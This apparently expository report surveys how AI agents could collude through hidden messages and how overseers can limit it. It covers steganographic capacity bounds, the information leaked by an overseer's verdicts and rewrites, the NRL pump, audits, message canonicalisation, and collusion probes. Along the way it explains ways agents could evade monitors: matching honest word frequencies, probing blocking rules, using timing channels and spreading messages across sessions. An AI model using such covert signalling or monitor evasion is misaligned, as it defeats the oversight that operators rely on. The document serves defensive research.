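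The colluder also has to know the honest probabilities accurately. If it uses two wordings 51% and 49% of the time when honest agents use them equally often, a budget of 0.02 lasts for about 100 choices. For the budget to last for 10,000 choices, the colluder's frequencies have to be within about 0.1 percentage points of the honest ones. An agent that can calculate its own word probabilities might manage this for a given prompt, but it may not know exactly what an honest copy would do after the same conversation.

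The overseer may also not know exactly what honest text looks like, which is another reason the law can fail. In the main example, it knew that honest text contained exactly 20% flips. Suppose it knows only that the figure is between 19% and 21%. If the true figure is 20%, the sender can raise it to 21% without leaving the honest range. That allows about 16,700 unusual symbols in a million uses, which can carry about 41,000 bits instead of 340.

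ZivariFard and colleagues list this uncertainty among several known ways to achieve a positive rate. A third agent can also help by adding random variation, which makes the overseer less sure what normal traffic looks like. The sender may also know something about the channel's current state that helps it match honest outputs more closely. Uncertainty about timing has a smaller effect. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which the sender picks one of T time slots, each n channel uses long, without the overseer knowing which. The amount the pair can hide then grows roughly as √(n log T), up to a limit proportional to n.

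Ahmadi and colleagues also show how an overseer can use what it knows to reduce the hidden amount. In their Gaussian model, the overseer predicts as much of the ordinary traffic as it can, subtracts its prediction and tests what remains. If σ₀² is the variance of this remainder in honest traffic and σ_B² is the variance of the receiver's noise, the pair can hide about

(σ₀²/σ_B²) × √(nδ)

nats. If the two variances are equal and δ is 0.02, that is about 20 bits in 10,000 uses. An overseer that predicts well enough to halve the remaining variance cuts this to 10 bits. For language models, better prediction might come from running a copy of the agent on the same conversation. But the formula requires the overseer to know exactly how variable the remainder is, and if honest wording is truly random, even a perfect copy can't predict which wording the agent will choose.

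## What the overseer's responses reveal, and what it can withhold

An overseer that never responds gives colluders nothing to learn from, but it also can't stop a hidden message. If it blocks or rewrites something, the agents may notice, which gives them feedback. The overseer therefore has to decide how much to show them, but honest agents need some of the same information to do their work.

### How much each response can carry

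A response can't carry more information than its own entropy, so an allow-or-block verdict carries at most 1 bit, as does the success-or-failure result of a task. A verdict usually carries less, because most messages pass. If the overseer blocks 1% of messages, a verdict has an entropy of h(0.01) ≈ 0.08 bit. Explanations let a response carry more. If each block comes with one of 31 standard reasons, the response has 32 possible values and can carry up to 5 bits.

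A returned rewrite can carry much more. The sender already knows what it wrote, X, so it learns at most H(T|X) from the delivered text T. In the earlier example, a message had 50 word choices and the paraphraser switched each one 30% of the time. Seeing the result gives the sender 50 × h(0.3) ≈ 44 bits per message. Silent logging, which records each message and delivers it unchanged, gives the sender no information unless it noticeably delays the message.

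| What the agents see | Upper limit over 200 messages |
|---|---|
| Nothing (silent logging) | 0 bits |
| One success-or-failure result for the whole task | 1 bit |
| Verdicts, with the exchange ending at the first block | 7.7 bits |
| Verdicts, with 1% of messages blocked | 16 bits |
| Verdicts, with half of messages blocked | 200 bits |
| Every rewrite, as in the example above | about 8,800 bits |

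Ending the exchange at the first block reveals little because there are only 201 possible outcomes, a block at one of the 200 messages or no block at all. But if the overseer wrongly blocks 1% of honest messages, this rule will cut short 87% of honest exchanges of this length. Even at 0.1%, it will cut short 18%.

These limits measure how much the agents learn, which can differ greatly from how much that helps them. Most of the 8,800 bits record random word choices, and on a memoryless channel they don't raise the capacity. But in the earlier example with two possible paraphrasers, a single bit nearly doubled what the pair could send. Ten well-chosen tests could in principle distinguish 1,024 possible blocking rules, though each failed test leaves the overseer a suspicious message to examine.

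The overseer's verdict can also carry a hidden message from the sender to its partner. If the partner gets a notice whenever the overseer blocks something, the sender can pass a bit by choosing whether to provoke a block. Dropping the message silently doesn't prevent this if the partner expects one and sees that none came.

### Acknowledgements and the pump

Computer security researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. A system that holds secrets (the "high" system) may receive messages from a less secret "low" system, but it must not send information back. But reliable delivery normally requires acknowledgements, and a malicious program on the high side can leak secrets by choosing when to send each acknowledgement.

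Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, first considered two ways to do without acknowledgements, both of which can lose data. If the low system writes into the high system's memory, it receives no report of whether an error occurred. If the high system instead reads from the low system's memory, the low system has no way to determine when it can safely delete a message.

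Their solution, the pump, is a trusted device between the two systems. It stores each message in a buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself. While the buffer has space, the response time is a fixed overhead that doesn't depend on the high system.

Two cooperating malicious programs can get around the buffer by letting it fill up. The pump then can't accept a new message until the high system removes an old one, so the high side controls the timing of every acknowledgement. Suppose it uses a delay of θ for 0 and 2θ for 1. The number of different signals that fit into a time k is

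N(k) = N(k − θ) + N(k − 2θ),

which is the rule that generates the Fibonacci numbers. N therefore grows by a factor of about 1.618 for each θ, and the capacity is log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bit per θ. If the high side can use any multiple of θ, it has a choice between responding and waiting at every step, and the capacity rises to 1 bit per θ. If the shortest possible delay is 10 milliseconds, that is 100 bits per second.

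Kang and Moskowitz reduce this leak by adding random delays to the acknowledgements. For example, if the delays made the low side misread 11% of the 0s and 1s, each acknowledgement would carry about half a bit instead of one. They say the pump doesn't change average delays when neither system contains a malicious program. An operator could instead cap the number of acknowledgements per second, but that would slow honest traffic all the time.

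*A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) describes working versions of the pump that also had to share capacity fairly between users and resist deliberate overloading. *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010) models the pump as a communication system with feedback and derives an upper limit on the leak.

An overseer of AI agents could use the same design. A relay would acknowledge every message immediately, in the same words, before checking it, and would deliver messages at times that don't depend on the check. The acknowledgement would show the sender only that the relay had received its message. But the partner's next reply would still show how the partner had understood the message, and the relay can't randomise the reply without damaging the agents' work.

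### What withholding costs honest work

If an overseer blocks messages without saying so, an honest agent gets no signal that it needs to rephrase, and its partner may wait for a message that never arrives. Silent logging avoids this problem but lets hidden messages through, so the overseer can act only afterwards. It suits work that someone will review before anything irreversible happens. The overseer could also hold messages back and give one verdict on each batch of 100. This limits the feedback to 0.01 bit per message, and the verdict comes too late to influence the rest of the batch. However, every message has to wait for its batch, and one false alarm holds up all 100.

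The overseer can easily hide the rewritten text from the sender by having the log show each agent its own original wording. But then the sender won't notice if the paraphraser changes a function's name. The overseer could show the sender only the parts of the rewrite that must match the original exactly, such as names and numbers. It would also have to rewrite replies, since the recipient could otherwise quote the rewritten text back to the sender.

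Success signals matter most to colluders that are still learning a code. In the earlier example, a pair needed at least 16 right-or-wrong signals to agree on a numbering of eight faults. An overseer could slow this down by reporting only totals. If each of 20 tasks has an even chance of success, the separate results can carry 20 bits, but the total carries only about 3.2. Honest agents would also find it harder to improve, because they wouldn't know which tasks they had failed. The overseer can't always withhold this signal, because an agent that can run a program's tests will see whether they pass.

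Clearing the agents' memory often enough removes a code they learned from earlier exchanges. A pair that needs 16 signals to learn a code and forgets everything after 10 will never finish learning it. This measure may hinder honest agents more than any other, because long projects depend on remembering earlier decisions. It also does not remove expectations that copies of a model share from training, or notes that agents have saved in files.

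### What a passive audit can't rule out

Silent logging gives the colluders no feedback, but it is useful only if the logs show what the colluders did. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that logs may not show this, even if the auditor knows exactly how often an honest agent would send each message. The auditor still lacks a trusted record of the private information behind each message.

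In their example, an agent reads an incident report and forwards it along one of 16 routes. The report also contains a private yes-or-no fact that has no bearing on the route. Each message names the route and includes one free choice, say between two wordings. An honest agent chooses at random, while a leaking agent uses one wording for "yes" and the other for "no". Both agents route every incident correctly, and if the two answers are equally common, each agent sends any given message as often as the other does. So the auditor can't tell the agent that fully reveals the private fact from the one that reveals nothing about it, even with a list of the correct routes.

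More generally, the logs are enough to determine how much an agent leaked only if, for every task, the task fully determines either the honest message or the remaining private information. This condition will rarely hold for agents writing ordinary prose, because they can word the same content in many ways.

Pandey and colleagues then tested a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 64 made-up incident records. The leaking sender generated up to 16 ordinary responses and picked one that a public rule mapped to the private bit. The receiver recovered the bit from all 8,192 messages. The sender chose the right route 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the honest model.

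Each monitor's score was its AUC, the probability that it rates a random leaking message as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Monitors that checked for unusual structure, wording or improbable text scored between 0.49 and 0.50. One that was given the selection rule scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on sets of 16. At a threshold that flagged 1 of 64 honest sets, it flagged 36 of 64 leaking sets.

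Even that monitor benefited from a flaw in the honest model, which mentioned private administrative details in nearly a fifth of its messages despite an instruction not to. Pandey and colleagues prove that, when both values of the bit are equally likely, the trace left by selection is proportional to how much honest messages already depend on the bit. A leaking agent is therefore harder to detect when the honest agent is more discreet. When they changed the sender so that it almost exactly preserved the honest message frequencies, the receiver still recovered the bit 97.7% of the time, while the monitor's AUC on sets of 16 fell to 0.54.

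An auditor that also knew the private bit and the rule separated the original leaking sender from the honest one perfectly. An overseer that runs the agents itself could therefore gain a lot by storing what each agent read alongside what it wrote. This would not be enough against a pair of agents that share a secret key, because they can make the wording look unrelated to the private bit. None of these senders learned from the auditor's responses, and Pandey and colleagues leave adaptive senders to future work.

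### Messages in a standard form

An overseer can do more by restricting what agents may send. Pandey and colleagues added a program that read the route from each message and replaced the message with one fixed string for that route, or with "REJECT" if it found no valid route. The receiver had used only the route, so its decisions stayed the same. The rule that had been used to read the private bit correctly every time was now right only 49.95% of the time, no better than guessing.

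This protection doesn't depend on knowing the sender's rule. Let ε be the fraction of messages with the wrong route. When the route is correct, the standard message follows from the task alone and reveals nothing about the private bit. Errors can therefore raise the receiver's chance of guessing the bit from 1/2 to at most 1/2 + ε. If m is the probability that the bit is 1 after the receiver has seen the message, the information it has gained is

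1 − h(m) ≤ 2|m − 1/2|.

The receiver's advantage over guessing is the average of |m − 1/2|, which is at most ε, so the message reveals at most 2ε bits about the private bit. In the test, 115 of 8,192 messages had the wrong route, which makes ε about 1.4% and the limit about 0.028 bits. A secret key doesn't let the colluders exceed this limit. They can leak more only by making more routing errors, which an overseer with a list of correct routes can count.

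The figure of 0.028 applies to a single bit whose two values are equally likely. For all the hidden information in a message, the paper's general limit is

h(ε) + ε log₂ 16 ≈ 0.16 bit.

This second limit also applies to long exchanges with feedback, although the paper covers only single messages. It limits the entropy of each message once the correct route is known, and the entropy of a whole exchange is at most the sum of these per-message entropies. At the same error rate, 200 messages could therefore carry at most 33 hidden bits, however the sender used feedback, provided the agents can't influence which incidents come next.

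The method works well here because each incident has only one correct message. The code reviewer from earlier sections could still hide 3 bits by choosing which of eight minor faults to enter in a form. The overseer could require a complete list in a fixed order, but that would change the job as well as the wording. Pandey and colleagues exclude receivers that need free text. A standard form also doesn't control when an agent sends a message, so colluders could still use timing unless a relay like the pump hides it.

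### Pooling evidence from many messages

Where agents do need free text, an overseer can look for patterns across many messages. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for agents run by different organisations, none of which can inspect the others' models. It combines five kinds of evidence:

- whether an agent's messages predict outcomes, such as who wins a contract, over repeated runs;
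- whether the pattern depends on which agent is which;
- changes in word frequencies;
- the timing of messages;
- the way agents use software tools.

Ghanem designed the study around colluders that adapt. In each round, a search program proposes changes to their code and keeps the version that the detector rates least suspicious, provided it still delivers enough hidden bits. However, the August 2026 paper contains no measurements. It labels every figure in its results tables as an illustrative placeholder, so it provides no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

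The search also uses the detector's numerical score, which can give much more information than a verdict. A score with 1,000 possible values can carry almost 10 bits. Colluders that saw only verdicts, or no feedback, would probably adapt more slowly. Running the same search under all three conditions would directly measure how much the overseer gains by withholding its responses.

Ghanem also argues that, below some fixed rate of hidden bits, no detector can do better than chance. This can be true for an exchange of a given length, or when colluders match honest behaviour exactly. Otherwise, by the square-root law, the rate that colluders can safely use falls as the exchange gets longer. The overseer benefits from this only if it combines its records. Ghanem warns that colluders could spread a message over several sessions to evade a detector that starts afresh each time, and suggests linking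 each agent's records across sessions.

### Looking inside the models

An overseer with access to the models can also examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise activations that accompany collusion. The training data came from four-agent committees in which two agents were instructed to steer a vote secretly.

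The researchers then applied the probes, without retraining, to blackjack games in which one agent counted cards and signalled to a partner through table talk. Each pair invented its own code. For each of four open-weight models, the best of five ways of combining the agents' activations had an AUC of at least 0.99. Reading the conversation was far less useful. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the honest ones, when it was told to look for suspicious behaviour.

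The test included only 20 honest games for each model, so a method with a perfect score could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 14%. Picking the best of five methods afterwards also inflates the result. On six other types of task, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In another test, agents approved each other's work without being able to check it, though nobody had told them to collude. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.73. Some of those agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded.

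The probes may also have learned to recognise the instruction to collude instead of the collusion itself. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained using Rose and colleagues' method couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers. A stronger probe, whose training data included refusers, separated them perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model processed.

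But probes don't depend entirely on a written instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into a model's weights, the stronger probe separated those agents from honest ones with an AUC of 0.995, although the test covered only ten scenarios. The probe did no better than chance on a set of episodes in which collusion arose without any instruction. A simple word-counting classifier did much better on those episodes, with an AUC of 0.89, because the agents discussed their collusion openly.

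Rose and colleagues assume in their experiments that agents don't react to monitoring. Mohsin and Rahman tested this assumption in a limited way. At a fixed threshold, their detector caught 87% of attempts when the agents knew nothing about it, 71% when the researchers warned them about it, and 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Most of the loss occurred because the detector's scores fell overall, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. The agents received no feedback on whether their evasion was working, and Mohsin and Rahman didn't test agents trained to evade the detector.

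### Comparing two readers of the same message

Hidden information must eventually affect what the receiver does. Anwar and colleagues therefore use the measure from their paraphraser experiment to detect hidden messages too. They compare the suspected receiver with a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, and define the steganographic gap as

Δ = I_receiver − I_trusted,

where each I is how much the message improves performance on a chosen task. Suppose both models answer 60% of questions correctly without it. With it, the receiver gets 90% right and the trusted model 70%. The gap is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points, so two thirds of the message's benefit to the receiver was unavailable to the trusted model.

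The overseer doesn't need to know what honest text looks like, so the method can work even when the hidden message leaves no statistical trace. But the overseer must choose the right task. In the incident-routing example, both readers would choose the same routes, so the gap would be zero. A gap would appear only if the overseer asked them about the private fact and knew the correct answer, which the passive auditor lacked.

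The two models must also be equally able in other respects, or the gap may reflect a difference in skill. The definition uses the best performance the receiver could achieve with the message, but a receiver that recognised the test could ignore the hidden content and make the measured gap disappear. The models in the loan and coin-flip tests described earlier used fixed codes, so those tests don't show how well the method would perform against colluders that adapt to the overseer's responses.

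### Acting on an alarm

An overseer that responds immediately to an alarm from any of these detectors lets the colluders know they triggered it while they can still adjust their messages. It can avoid this by waiting until the exchange is over to withdraw the agents' work.

Waiting doesn't help if a developer later uses the alarms to train the model. One alarm gives a pair at most 1 bit, but 10,000 training episodes could supply up to 10,000, and every later copy would inherit what the model had learned. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Mathew and colleagues in which collusion emerged while agents trained against an overseer. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping at least one detector out of training and using it only to check the finished model.
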